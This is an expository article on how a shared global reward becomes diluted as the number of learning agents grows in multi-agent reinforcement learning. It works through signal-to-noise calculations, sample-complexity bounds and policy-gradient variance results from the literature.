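# Dilution of a global reward as the number of learning agents grows

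## Many learners, one reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. Designers often train all of the programs on a global reward, a single number that scores the whole group. As the group grows, each program's effect on that number becomes small compared with the combined effect of the others. This dilution slows learning, and in large groups it can make learning fail altogether.

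### Agents, policies and rewards

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes reinforcement learning with a single learner as a loop. An agent, which is any entity that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions, picks an action. The environment then changes state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the agent learns by adjusting the policy to increase the total reward over time. One complete run of the loop, such as a game of chess from the first move to the last, is an episode. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try different actions, some of them more or less at random, and shift towards those followed by higher rewards.

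With several agents, the environment responds to their joint action, meaning all of their actions together. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with level-based foraging, a small game in which robots move about a grid and collect items. Every robot and item has a skill level, and a group of robots next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's. Each robot has six possible actions.

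A single central learner could in principle control all the robots, but it would have to choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions with three robots and 7,776 with five. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, argued for many learners because the space of possible policies in a large system is too big for one learner to search, whereas each of many agents faces a small choice. Some systems also can't use a central controller. A car in city traffic has to drive itself, and a search-and-rescue robot may be out of radio contact.

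Many training methods take a middle course called centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use information that the agents will lack afterwards, such as one another's policies or a joint estimate of how well the group is doing. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts any such information or coordination as centralized training. Once training ends, each agent must act only on its own observations.

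A designer who splits the problem among many learners must decide what reward each agent should get. This question does not arise with a single learner, and Wolpert and Tumer put it at the centre of their field. N is the number of agents, a_i is the action of agent i, and a_-i is the set of actions of all the others. The global reward G(a_i, a_-i), called the "world utility" in the collective-intelligence papers, is one number that scores the whole group's actions. The private reward g_i is the number that agent i learns to increase, and it may differ from G. For a warehouse with a hundred robots, an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a designer could reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all hundred whenever any one of them completes an order. The second option is the shared-reward setup, g_i = G for every i, which is called "common reward" in textbooks and a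 "team game" in the collective-intelligence papers.

### Why designers share the reward

A shared reward is attractive because it removes an agent's incentive to gain at the team's expense. In the foraging game, a robot rewarded only for the items it helps to collect can gain by reaching an item before a teammate does, even when the team would do better if the robot went elsewhere. The extreme case is the tragedy of the commons, in which each party pursues its own gain and the whole group ends up worse off.

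Setting g_i = G removes the conflict by giving every agent the same payoff. If agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward changes by exactly as much as G does, so no agent can gain at the group's expense. Collective-intelligence research calls a private reward "factored" when such a change always moves it in the same direction as G.

Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* treats this as the trivial answer to the problem of incentives. If a designer can choose the private rewards and count on the agents to reach an equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own action, then giving every agent G is enough. The guarantee is only local, because a team can settle on a joint action that no agent can improve alone but several could improve by changing together.

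Sharing G is also convenient. Many tasks come with a score only for the whole system, such as the throughput of a data network or the quality of the scientific data that a fleet of planetary rovers collects. A designer who shares G does not have to work out what each agent contributed, and the system only has to compute one number and broadcast it to every agent.

The case of OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, has both the appeal of sharing and an early sign of its cost, and this with only five agents on a team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called team spirit, written τ, that blends each hero's own reward ρ_i with the team's average ρ̄:

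r_i = (1 − τ) ρ_i + τ ρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps only what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. The designers ultimately cared about τ = 1, because they wanted actions that helped the whole team succeed. But they found that a lower τ early in training reduced the variance of the gradient, the estimated direction in which to change the policy. Each hero then got clearer feedback on its own skill in a fight.

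### A share price as feedback

Tumer and Wolpert compare a well-designed collective to a well-run firm, in which G is the bottom line, the agents are the employees, and the private rewards are their pay packages. Stock options align employees' interests with the firm's. But they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, and Tumer and Wolpert say this is because employees of large companies have difficulty seeing how any one decision affects the stock price.

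Suppose the company's value is the only feedback an employee gets, and each employee's choices typically raise or lower it by about $1,000 a week, independently of what the others do. In a firm of ten, an employee's nine colleagues together shift the value by about $3,000 a week, because independent changes partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of people. If the employee tries a new way of working that adds $1,000 a week, averaging over nine weeks reduces the noise from colleagues to the size of that effect. In a firm of ten thousand, the 9,999 colleagues shift the value by about $100,000 a week, and averaging takes 9,999 weeks, or about 192 years, to do the same.

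The new way of working is worth as much in the large firm as in the small one, but its effect is harder to see in the number that the employee watches. A real share price would make it harder still, because markets add movements that no employee causes. A learning agent with g_i = G is in much the same position, and it usually starts with no knowledge of how the system works.

The word "dilution" has been used for this problem since at least 1999. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) simulated 168 agents that each picked a night of the week to visit a bar. They attributed the slow learning under the global reward G to the reward signal being "diluted" by the large number of agents. In their survey, Tumer and Wolpert treat the effect of one agent's actions as signal and the effects of the others' actions as noise, which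 swamps the signal when there are enough agents. They judged that shared reward works well for small groups but does not scale to hundreds or thousands of agents.

Recent papers make the same diagnosis. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call the problem cross-agent noise. The shared return depends on all the agents, so randomness in the others' behaviour enters each agent's learning signal, and this noise grows with N. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which concerns teams of language models, says more plainly that under a shared reward, each agent's reward depends on the luck of all the others.

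### Free riding, delay and moving targets

Other difficulties produce similar symptoms, and the share-price example in particular is easy to confuse with free riding. A free rider gains by shirking because it would have to supply all of its own effort but would receive only a small share of the benefit. Chang (2001), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a new MBA at a multibillion-dollar company who creates $1 million of shareholder value and might get back less than one dollar of it through stock options. This employee may know exactly what the work was worth but lacks a motive to do it.

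Under g_i = G, each agent has an incentive to contribute. Agent i's reward rises by the full amount that G rises and depends on nothing else, so shirking can increase it only by increasing G. Dividing G into N equal parts would not bring back free riding, because it would scale down the signal and noise in every agent's reward by the same factor of N and leave the best action unchanged.

Dilution and free riding are separate problems, because fixing one can leave the other in place. Dilution would remain if the company paid the MBA the entire change in its value. The MBA would be fully motivated again, but the pay would also vary with the work of every other employee, so the MBA still couldn't tell which habits had helped. Free riding would remain if the options stayed as they are and an accountant reported exactly what each of the MBA's decisions added to the company. Learning would be easy,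 but the MBA would still gain less than a dollar by acting on it.

Real option schemes suffer from both a weak incentive and a poor signal. The observation that options are less effective in large companies than in small ones is therefore weaker evidence for dilution, since a weak incentive alone would have the same effect. Simulated agents give a cleaner case because they gain nothing by working less. In the bar simulation of Wolpert and colleagues, the agents that learned from G reached the best possible outcome, but slowly, as one would expect from a sound incentive and a poor signal.

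Delay is a separate problem. When a reward arrives long after the actions that led to it, a learner has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Albrecht and colleagues call this temporal credit assignment and distinguish it from multi-agent credit assignment, where the uncertainty is about whose action counted. In their example of the latter, three robots try to collect an item at the same moment, and all three immediately receive a reward of +1. Two of them lift the item, while the third robot's level is too low for its action to have any effect. The reward reinforces that action anyway. Dilution is the form this problem takes as the number of agents rises, and it can be severe even in a task that lasts a single step.

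In longer tasks, assigning credit over time and assigning it among agents make each other harder, and a remedy for one may worsen the other. OpenAI Five's designers added small immediate rewards for events such as gaining gold, so that the heroes would not have to learn from wins and losses alone. They noted that these rewards could add variance if one agent was rewarded for another's good action. They used team spirit to try to address this.

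Learning agents also face non-stationarity, because each agent's policy changes as it learns and so changes the environment for the others. Albrecht and colleagues describe how each agent adapts to others that are also adapting, which can send learning round in cycles. This problem is distinct from dilution, since each can occur without the other. If the policies of all the agents except agent i are frozen, agent i's environment becomes stationary. But if the frozen policies still pick actions partly at random, G still varies from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to agent i, and agent i's own effect is as hard to find as before. Conversely, a single teammate whose policy drifts steadily, with no randomness in its actions, makes the environment non-stationary for agent i without adding cross-agent noise.

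Both problems tend to get worse as the group grows, since each new agent is one more learner to adapt to and one more source of variation in G. Slower learning in a larger team therefore does not by itself show that dilution is the cause.

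## How much of the reward an agent can trace to itself

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) describes dilution in terms of an agent's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the effect the agent has to detect divided by the standard deviation of everything else in its reward. In the simplest case, the global reward G is a sum of N contributions, one from each agent, and how fast the ratio falls as N grows can be worked out with elementary statistics.

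### Comparing two actions

Suppose agent i has two actions, and the better one adds 1 more to G than the other. Each of the other N − 1 agents adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of everyone else. Agent i sees only G. It tries each action n times and prefers the one with the higher average G.

One teammate's contribution has a variance of 1/4. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the teammates together give G a variance of (N − 1)/4, and averaging over n trials divides this by n. Agent i then subtracts one average from the other, which doubles the variance to (N − 1)/(2n). The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of its random error, is the square root:

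standard error = √((N − 1)/(2n))

The true difference is 1. Agent i needs n = 2(N − 1) trials of each action for this difference to equal two standard errors, and it will then pick the better action about 98% of the time.

| Agents (N) | Signal-to-noise ratio in one trial | Trials of each action for a gap of two standard errors | Chance of picking the better action after 18 trials of each |
|---|---|---|---|
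| 10 | 0.67 | 18 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 198 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1,998 | 58% |

The ratio falls in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of trials needed, so that number grows in proportion to N. The variance of a policy gradient grows similarly. Yang and Liu split this variance into a part from the agent's own exploration and a part proportional to N − 1.

All the agents can run their comparisons at once, because each trial for one agent is also a trial for the others. A team of 1,000 therefore needs 3,996 trials in total, after which about 23 agents will still prefer the wrong action. If each agent could see its own contribution, one trial of each action would be enough for a team of any size.

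The number of trials also depends on the size of agent i's effect. If its choice moves G by d instead of 1, it needs 2(N − 1)/d² trials of each action. In a team of 1,000, an agent whose choice moves G by 10 needs only 20 trials of each action. Dilution is therefore weak for a few influential agents, such as a dispatcher who directs a whole fleet, even when it is severe for everyone else.

### Sum or average

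Some systems give each agent the average contribution, G/N, instead of the sum. Dividing by N shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so agent i still needs 2(N − 1) trials of each action.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) show in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that an equally shared reward converges to the mean individual reward as the team grows, so its variance goes to zero. They infer that in the limit the reward carries no information about any agent's policy. But multiplying the reward by N would restore the variance without giving any agent new information.

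Radke and colleagues measure information by the entropy of the team reward, which is the uncertainty about its value. Entropy depends on how probable the values are, not on how far apart they are. In the two-action example, with agent i also choosing at random, entropy rises from 2.7 bits at N = 10 to 6.0 bits at N = 1,000, whether the reward is the sum or the average. But the information about agent i's own action falls from about 0.08 bits per trial to 0.0007. Their conclusion that credit assignment gets harder in large teams still holds, though not because the variance of the average shrinks.

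The scale of the reward can affect some algorithms. For example, a policy-gradient learner with a fixed step size updates its policy more slowly if its rewards are N times smaller. The designer can correct this by rescaling the reward, but that doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio.

### Teammates who explore less

The noise in the example comes entirely from teammates varying their actions. If they all repeat the same actions, agent i needs to try each of its own actions only once, however large the team is.

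Learning agents are usually in between. Suppose each agent has a usual action and explores by departing from it with probability e. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that the probability that at least one of N agents explores is 1 − (1 − e)^N. With e = 0.05, at least one agent explores in 40% of trials in a team of ten, and in more than 99% of trials in a team of a hundred.

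Lowering e for everyone looks like a remedy, but it also means that each agent tries its alternative less often. Over m trials, agent i takes its unusual action about em times and its usual one about (1 − e)m times. If each departure changes a contribution by 1, the teammates' total has variance (N − 1)e(1 − e), and the variance of agent i's comparison is

(N − 1)e(1 − e) × [1/(em) + 1/((1 − e)m)] = (N − 1)/m

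Reaching a gap of two standard errors takes about 4(N − 1) trials in total whether the agents explore half the time or one time in twenty, because the exploration rate cancels out. The agents can do somewhat better by taking turns. If one explores while the rest keep their actions fixed, and nothing else is random, the team can test everyone in N + 1 trials. That number still grows with N, and the agents have to coordinate their turns.

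In *An RL Approach to Common-Interest Continuous Action Games*, Rodríguez, Vrancx and colleagues (2012) observed the same trade-off with just two learners. The covariance between one learner's action and the shared reward was low at first, while both learners explored widely. It peaked once they had narrowed their search to the same region, then dropped to zero as they stopped varying their actions.

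Stopping exploration early also has drawbacks. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014) note in *CLEANing the Reward* that agents that don't explore keep exploiting knowledge that is often incomplete or wrong. Agents can also learn policies that work only while their teammates explore. In one of the paper's tests, G was high when the agents' actions added up to roughly a target amount, and performance fell when the agents stopped exploring after 1,000 episodes.

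### Teammates who vary together

The example also assumes that teammates vary independently, which lets much of their variation cancel out. If every pair of teammates has a correlation of ρ, the number of trials of each action becomes

n = 2(N − 1)[1 + (N − 2)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, a team of 100 needs about 2,140 trials instead of 198, and a team of 1,000 needs about 201,000 instead of 1,998. The number now grows with the square of N. Such correlations arise easily when agents respond to a common cue, as drivers do when it rains. If agent i can see the cue, it can remove much of the noise by comparing rainy days only with other rainy days. Negative correlations reduce the noise, and it disappears if the teammates offset one another so that their total never changes.

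A correlation between the teammates' actions and agent i's own is more harmful, because more trials don't correct it. Suppose that in a team of 100, each teammate is 10 percentage points more likely to add 1 when agent i happens to take its worse action. The teammates then add 9.9 to the apparent value of that action, which outweighs the true difference of 1, so agent i becomes more confident in the wrong choice with further trials.

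Dilution is less of a problem when agents share a single policy. *Mean-field control* is an approximation for large populations in which each agent depends on the others only through the overall distribution of their states and actions. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) applies it to identical, interchangeable agents under a central controller. This reduces the problem to learning about one representative agent, whereas the general problem needs a number of samples exponential in N. In the two-action example, if all N agents are known to have the same better action, the controller has only one decision to learn, and switching all the agents together changes G by N.

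### Noise from outside the team

Weather, faulty sensors and other outside causes can also change G. If they add independent noise with variance σ² to each trial, agent i needs n = 2(N − 1) + 8σ² trials of each action. With σ = 10, that means 818 trials in a team of ten and 998 in a team of a hundred, an increase of only about a fifth. In a team of 1,000 the number is 2,798, most of it due to teammates. Slow learning in a small team may therefore have little to do with dilution, and an agent that sees only G cannot easily distinguish outside noise from the effects of its teammates' actions. Matignon and colleagues list this as one of the main difficulties for agents that learn independently.

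Noise that changes slowly is easier to handle than noise drawn afresh in every trial. In *All learning is local*, Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003) treat the global reward G as the agent's own reward plus a term that drifts by small random steps. They estimate both parts with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. They tested it with ten agents on a grid, where G was the sum of the agents' separate rewards. In a typical run, most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy and three settled on slightly worse ones. About half of the ordinary learners also found the best policy, but "unlearned" it when their teammates improved and G shifted. The filter depends on the teammates' total being partly predictable, so it would not help in the two-action example, where the noise is drawn afresh in every trial.

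### Rewards that are not sums

If the team succeeds only when every agent succeeds, agent i's action affects the reward only when all the others act correctly. If each agent acts correctly half the time, this happens in one trial in 512 for a team of ten and one in 524,288 for a team of twenty. The reward is nearly always zero, so agent i has little random variation to average away. A single success would show it the right action, but the wait for one grows exponentially with the number of agents.

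*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) analyzes N agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its proof uses a reward that the agents earn only when all choose 1. A policy-gradient estimate from one trial then points in a direction that improves the reward with probability 0.5^N, or about once in a thousand trials for ten agents, and is zero in all other trials. The paper states the result for a reward that the agents earn whenever they all agree, but under that rule the true gradient at these equal probabilities is zero, so no direction is correct. In the all-choose-1 case, the variance of the estimate falls as N grows, but the average gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls too.

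*Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar exponential decline for a task with continuous actions. The agents draw their actions from a bell curve and reach the goal only if all of them succeed. The paper's experiment had two agents, so the evidence for how the problem grows with the number of agents comes from the derivation.

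Tasks in which everyone must succeed get easier as the team improves. In a team of 100 where each teammate succeeds 99% of the time, agent i's action decides the outcome in 37% of trials, and about seven trials of each action are enough to compare them.

The opposite happens when one success is enough for the whole team. Agent i then makes a difference only when all the others fail. If each agent succeeds 10% of the time, the others all fail in 39% of trials in a team of ten, but in only about one trial in 34,000 in a team of a hundred. Better teammates make agent i's contribution harder to see. Agent i's failure to learn does little harm in the larger team, because that team almost always succeeds without it.

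### A limit on every learner that sees only the global reward

Independent agents treat one another as noise. A cleverer algorithm could plan everyone's trials centrally and work backwards from the results. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit that applies even to such an algorithm. In their model each agent earns a local reward between 0 and 1, and the global reward is the average of these. The aim is to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, for some fixed ε below 0.05. For any algorithm that learns only from the global reward, they showed that there is a problem on which it needs at least

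m ≥ (0.32N + log(1/4)) / log(N + 1)

trials, where the logarithms are natural. The problem is very simple. It lasts one step and has a single state, and each agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. No part of it is random once the problem is fixed.

The proof counts the policies the algorithm could end up with. The global reward can take only N + 1 values, from 0/N to N/N, so m trials can produce at most (N + 1)^m different sequences of rewards. A deterministic algorithm's final policy depends only on that sequence, so there are at most (N + 1)^m possible final policies. Suppose a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent. Any one policy is then right for about half the agents, and the probability that it is right for 90% or more is at most e^(−0.32N). If m is below the bound, the probability that even one of the possible final policies is that good is less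 than 1/4. So for at least one assignment of right actions, the algorithm's final policy is right for fewer than 90% of the agents. A similar argument applies to the expected performance of algorithms that make random choices.

The algorithm has to learn N yes-or-no facts, and each trial delivers one number with only N + 1 possible values. The lower bound on the number of trials grows almost in proportion to N but is modest, at 7 trials for 100 agents and 47 for 1,000. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng suggest that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days, whereas the bound is only about 2,780. For ten agents, the bound is less than one trial and therefore uninformative.

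The independent learners in the two-action example face the same problem and need 3,996 trials with 1,000 agents. The bound therefore does not show how much of their difficulty better coordination could remove. The bound is also a worst case over problems, and an algorithm that knew in advance that all agents had the same right action would need only one trial.

Local rewards change the picture. If each agent sees its own 0 or 1, one trial solves the whole problem at any N. Bagnell and Ng extend this to longer tasks in which agents affect their neighbours, and prove that a number of trials proportional to log N is enough. They assume that:

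- the algorithm knows which agents are neighbours, and no agent has more than a fixed number of them;
- an exploration policy is available that tries every action in every local situation with at least some minimum probability.

The algorithm follows the exploration policy, uses the data to estimate how each agent's state changes and what it earns, and then computes the best policy for the estimated model. Every trial supplies data about all N agents. The chance of a bad estimate for any one agent falls exponentially with the number of trials, so keeping all N estimates accurate requires only a factor of log N more trials. An error in one estimate can spread only to nearby agents within the length of the task, and each agent's reward has a weight of only 1/N in the global reward. The result covers only the number of trials, and the computing time can still be very large.

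Bagnell and Ng also ran an experiment on a simulated ring of computers. A machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed, and the agents decide which machines to reboot. With the global reward, the number of samples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With neighbourhood rewards, it stayed about the same at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents, although this method does not guarantee the best policy for the whole group.

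Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, give newer bounds for policy-gradient learning. Their method uses a graph of which agents can affect which others to leave out rewards that an agent's action could not yet have influenced. If each agent affects only a few others, the number of samples sufficient to guarantee convergence grows roughly as N² with the graph and N³ without it. If every agent affects every other almost immediately, the advantage nearly disappears. Bagnell and Ng's lower bound, by contrast, is the number of samples that some problems require. Le and Ta also define the global reward as a sum and hold the permitted error fixed as N grows, which is stricter than permitting the same error in an average.

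## How policy-gradient variance grows with the number of agents

An agent that learns by policy gradient shifts its action probabilities a little at a time, in a direction it estimates from the reward, rather than keeping a separate average for each action. The other agents' actions affect the reward and therefore this estimate, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls with N at the same rate as when an agent compares two averages.

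### From one trial to an estimate

Agent i's policy depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ_i. The basic method, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient for a one-step task as follows:

1. Every agent draws an action from its policy, and the team receives G(a_i, a_-i).
2. Agent i computes its score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability that its policy gave to a_i. Moving θ_i along the score makes a_i more likely next time.
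3. Agent i multiplies the score by G.
4. It averages this product over a batch of trials and moves θ_i in the resulting direction.

Over many trials, the product averages to the true gradient of the expected reward. The score averages zero under the agent's own policy, so any part of G unrelated to a_i cancels in the long run. For the same reason, agent i can subtract from G any baseline that does not depend on a_i. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the estimate from the full return as unbiased but often very noisy, and notes that a baseline can cut the variance dramatically without changing the expected gradient.

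Agent i's score depends only on its own action, but G depends on every agent's action. In a single trial, a lucky draw of actions by the teammates scales up agent i's score just as a good choice by agent i would. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the return is a sum of the agents' contributions. They split the team's advantage, which is how much better a joint action does than the policies' average, into agent i's part and a part due to everyone else, which acts as noise. They conclude that the gradient's variance grows roughly linearly with the number of agents, but their derivation gives only an upper bound, and the growth is faster than linear if the teammates' contributions are positively correlated.

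### An example with exact numbers

Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1 with probability one half, and G is the sum of their choices. Agent i has one parameter θ_i, the log-odds of choosing 1, so the score for its choice a_i is a_i − 1/2. A small increase in θ_i raises both the probability that agent i chooses 1 and the expected value of G by a quarter of that increase, so the true gradient is 1/4 for any N.

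The mean reward is N/2. If agent i subtracts it as a baseline, its estimate from one trial is

(G − N/2)(a_i − 1/2) = (a_i − 1/2)² + (a_i − 1/2) × Σ_{j≠i} (a_j − 1/2)

The first term on the right is 1/4 in every trial, whichever action agent i takes. It is the whole signal and contains no noise. The second term averages zero and comes from the teammates. Its variance is 1/4 times the variance of their total, (N − 1)/4, which gives

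variance = (N − 1)/16

signal-to-noise ratio = (1/4) / √((N − 1)/16) = 1/√(N − 1)

In a team of ten, suppose agent i chooses 1, the better action, and only three of its nine teammates do the same. G is then 4, one below the mean, so the estimate is −1/2 and the update makes the better action less likely. With ten agents, a one-trial estimate has the correct sign 50% of the time, has the wrong sign 25% of the time, and is zero otherwise. With 1,000 agents, it still has the correct sign 50% of the time, but it has the wrong sign 47% of the time.

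Without the baseline, the estimate is much noisier. Its variance is

(N² + N − 1)/16 = N²/16 + (N − 1)/16

The N²/16 term appears because the mean reward, N/2, multiplies agent i's score in every trial. Because the team's reward is always large, the agent strongly reinforces whatever action it took. This would happen even if every teammate contributed exactly 1/2 each time, so the term is not cross-agent noise, and subtracting the constant N/2 from the reward removes it.

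| Agents (N) | Variance, raw reward | Ratio, raw reward | Variance, mean subtracted | Ratio, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.096 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 631 | 0.010 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 62,562 | 0.001 | 62 | 0.032 |

When the mean reward is subtracted, the gradient reaches twice its standard error after 4(N − 1) trials, or 3,996 trials for 1,000 agents. Two-action comparisons need the same number. With the raw reward, 1,000 agents need about 4 million trials.

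Leaving out the baseline can therefore make dilution look much worse than it is. At N = 100, 99% of the raw variance comes from the mean reward. Yang and Liu avoided this problem by subtracting the exact expected reward when they measured gradient variance in a congestion game. They found that the variance grew almost in proportion to N.

### When agents share parameters

Designers often train a single policy and give every agent a copy of it. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe a version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, that trains one shared policy on the sum of all the agents' objectives. In the 0/1 example, all N agents would share one θ, and its gradient estimate would be the sum of the N individual estimates. The scores add up to G − N/2, so the sum is

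Σ_i (G − N/2)(a_i − 1/2) = (G − N/2)²

A square is never negative, so no trial's update moves the policy in the wrong direction. When G is above its mean, most agents have chosen 1 and the update makes 1 more likely, and when G is below its mean, most have chosen 0 and the update makes 0 less likely.

The true gradient is now N/4 and the variance is N(N − 1)/8, so the ratio is

√(N / (2(N − 1)))

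This ratio is 0.75 for ten agents and 0.71 for a thousand, because the signal grows with N about as fast as the noise. It also depends on the baseline. With the raw reward, the ratio for shared parameters is about 1/√N, and the team looks as diluted as one whose members learn separately.

Many teams fall between these cases. Suppose there are several roles with M agents in each, and the agents in a role share a parameter. The ratio for each parameter is then

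√(M / (N + M − 2))

Setting M = 1 gives the result for separate learners, and M = N gives the result for full sharing. A team of 1,000 agents, with 100 in each of ten roles, has a ratio of 0.30, about the same as a team of twelve separate learners. In a large team, the ratio depends mainly on the number of roles.

An experiment with interchangeable agents and shared parameters may therefore show little slowdown at N = 1,000, but it would not show how quickly a thousand agents learn when each has something different to learn. Agents that share a neural network can also have different roles. If they act differently according to what they observe, each behaviour may depend on only some of the agents' trials.

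The same formula applies when all N agents share one parameter but only M of them affect the reward. In a delivery fleet, for example, only a few robots may be carrying a parcel. The idle robots' scores still enter the sum and add noise but no signal.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, analyze a similar problem in a single agent that acts over many turns, such as a language model that debugs code. Some training methods multiply the scores of all the turns by one number based on the final reward. Turns that don't affect the outcome then add variance without adding signal. When only a small fraction ρ of the turns matters, a method that judges each turn separately and accurately has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than these methods, by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. In a simulated task where they could set ρ exactly, this rule explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured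 advantage over a fifty-fold range of ρ. The formula for the delivery fleet gives the same scaling, with M/N in place of ρ.

### A bound for longer tasks and other rewards

The 0/1 example has only one step, and its reward is a plain sum. Kuba and colleagues proved a bound for tasks with many steps and any form of reward, provided the agents draw their actions independently given the state.

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after the team takes joint action a in state s. Averaging Q over the joint actions the team might take gives V(s), the value of the state. The advantage of the joint action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If only some agents' actions are known, averaging Q over the other agents' actions gives a value for the partial joint action.

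Suppose the agents reveal their actions one at a time. Lemma 1 of the paper states that the team's advantage is the sum of the changes in expected reward at each step:

A(s, a) = Σ_i A^i(s, a_1, …, a_{i−1}, a_i)

Each term is the change in value when agent i reveals its action, with the earlier agents' actions known and the later ones averaged. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving the final value minus the initial one. Suppose two agents each choose 1 with probability one half and earn a reward of 1 only if both choose it. The expected reward starts at 1/4, rises to 1/2 when agent 1 reveals a 1, and rises to 1 when agent 2 does the same. The changes of 1/4 and 1/2 add up to the advantage of 3/4. If agent 2 goes first, its change is 1/4 and agent 1's is 1/2, so the lemma does not determine how much credit each agent deserves.

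By Lemma 2, the variance of the advantage is likewise the sum of the average variances at each step. In the two-agent game, agent 1's reveal adds 1/16 and agent 2's adds 1/8, for a total of 3/16.

Lemma 3 removes the dependence on order. It uses each agent's local advantage, which is the value of the agent's action minus the average value over its possible actions, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The variance of the team's advantage is at most the sum of the variances of the local advantages. In the two-agent game, each local advantage has a variance of 1/8, so the lemma gives an upper bound of 1/4, while the true variance is 3/16.

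Theorem 1 then compares two gradient estimates for agent i. The centralized estimate multiplies the score by Q(s, a), which depends on the actions that all the agents happened to take. The decentralized estimate multiplies it by Q^i(s, a_i), which averages over the others' actions. Both have the same mean, but the centralized estimate has extra variance of at most

(N − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

The symbols are:

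- N, the number of agents, which the paper writes as n;
- ε, the largest size of any agent's local advantage, in any state and for any actions;
- B, the greatest length of agent i's score;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

The proof uses the fact that the two estimates have the same mean, so their variances differ by the average of the product of the score's squared length and (Q(s, a) − Q^i(s, a_i))². The squared length is at most B². The average of the second factor is the variance in Q caused by the other agents' actions, which Lemma 3 bounds by a sum of N − 1 terms, each at most ε². Summing over time steps with weights γ^(2t) gives the factor 1/(1 − γ²). This last step treats the time steps as uncorrelated, although steps within a single episode are generally correlated.

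In the 0/1 example, γ = 0 and B = ε = 1/2, so the bound is (N − 1)/16, which is exactly the extra variance that the teammates cause.

In other tasks the bound can be far higher than the variance that the other agents add. If ten agents earn 1 only when all of them choose 1, the extra variance is about 0.00024, whereas the bound is 0.56, some 2,300 times as large. The bound can also stay high when the teammates have stopped exploring and cause no variance, because ε covers actions that they no longer take. So the theorem limits how much variance the other agents can add, but they may add less in a particular task. The bound itself grows linearly only if ε and B stay the same as the team grows.

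The theorem also does not show that agents can avoid dilution by learning independently, because it assumes that both value functions are exact. An agent that sees only G has to learn Q^i from sampled rewards, which contain the same noise from its teammates. Kuba and colleagues also show that a baseline that takes the other agents' actions into account can remove N from the bound.

Theorem 1 concerns fresh trials, but PPO and similar algorithms reuse trials from a slightly older policy. They correct for this by weighting each trial by a ratio, the new probability of an action divided by the old one. An algorithm that multiplies the ratios of all the agents together gives their actions another way into the estimate. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) shows that the product then has a variance of

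Π_j (1 + χ_j²) − 1

where χ_j² measures how far agent j's policy has moved since the trial. If it is 0.01 for every agent, the variance is 0.10 for ten agents, 1.7 for a hundred and about 21,000 for a thousand. The shared-policy version of PPO that Kuba and colleagues describe avoids this growth by weighting each agent's term only by that agent's own ratio.

### Why variance alone is a poor measure

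Changing the reward in the 0/1 example can make the variance fall or rise steeply with N while the difficulty of learning stays almost the same. The table compares three rewards, each with its mean subtracted.

| Reward | Variance, N = 10 | Variance, N = 1,000 | Ratio, N = 10 | Ratio, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the choices | 0.0056 | 0.00006 | 0.33 | 0.032 |
| Sum of the choices | 0.56 | 62 | 0.33 | 0.032 |
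| Square of the sum | 59 | 62 million | 0.33 | 0.032 |

Variance alone is a misleading measure of how team size affects learning, because the true gradient also changes with N. The gradient is 1/(4N) for the average and N/4 for the square, which almost exactly offsets the difference in noise. By variance alone, learning would look easier for a team of 1,000 than for a team of ten under the average, and far harder under the square.

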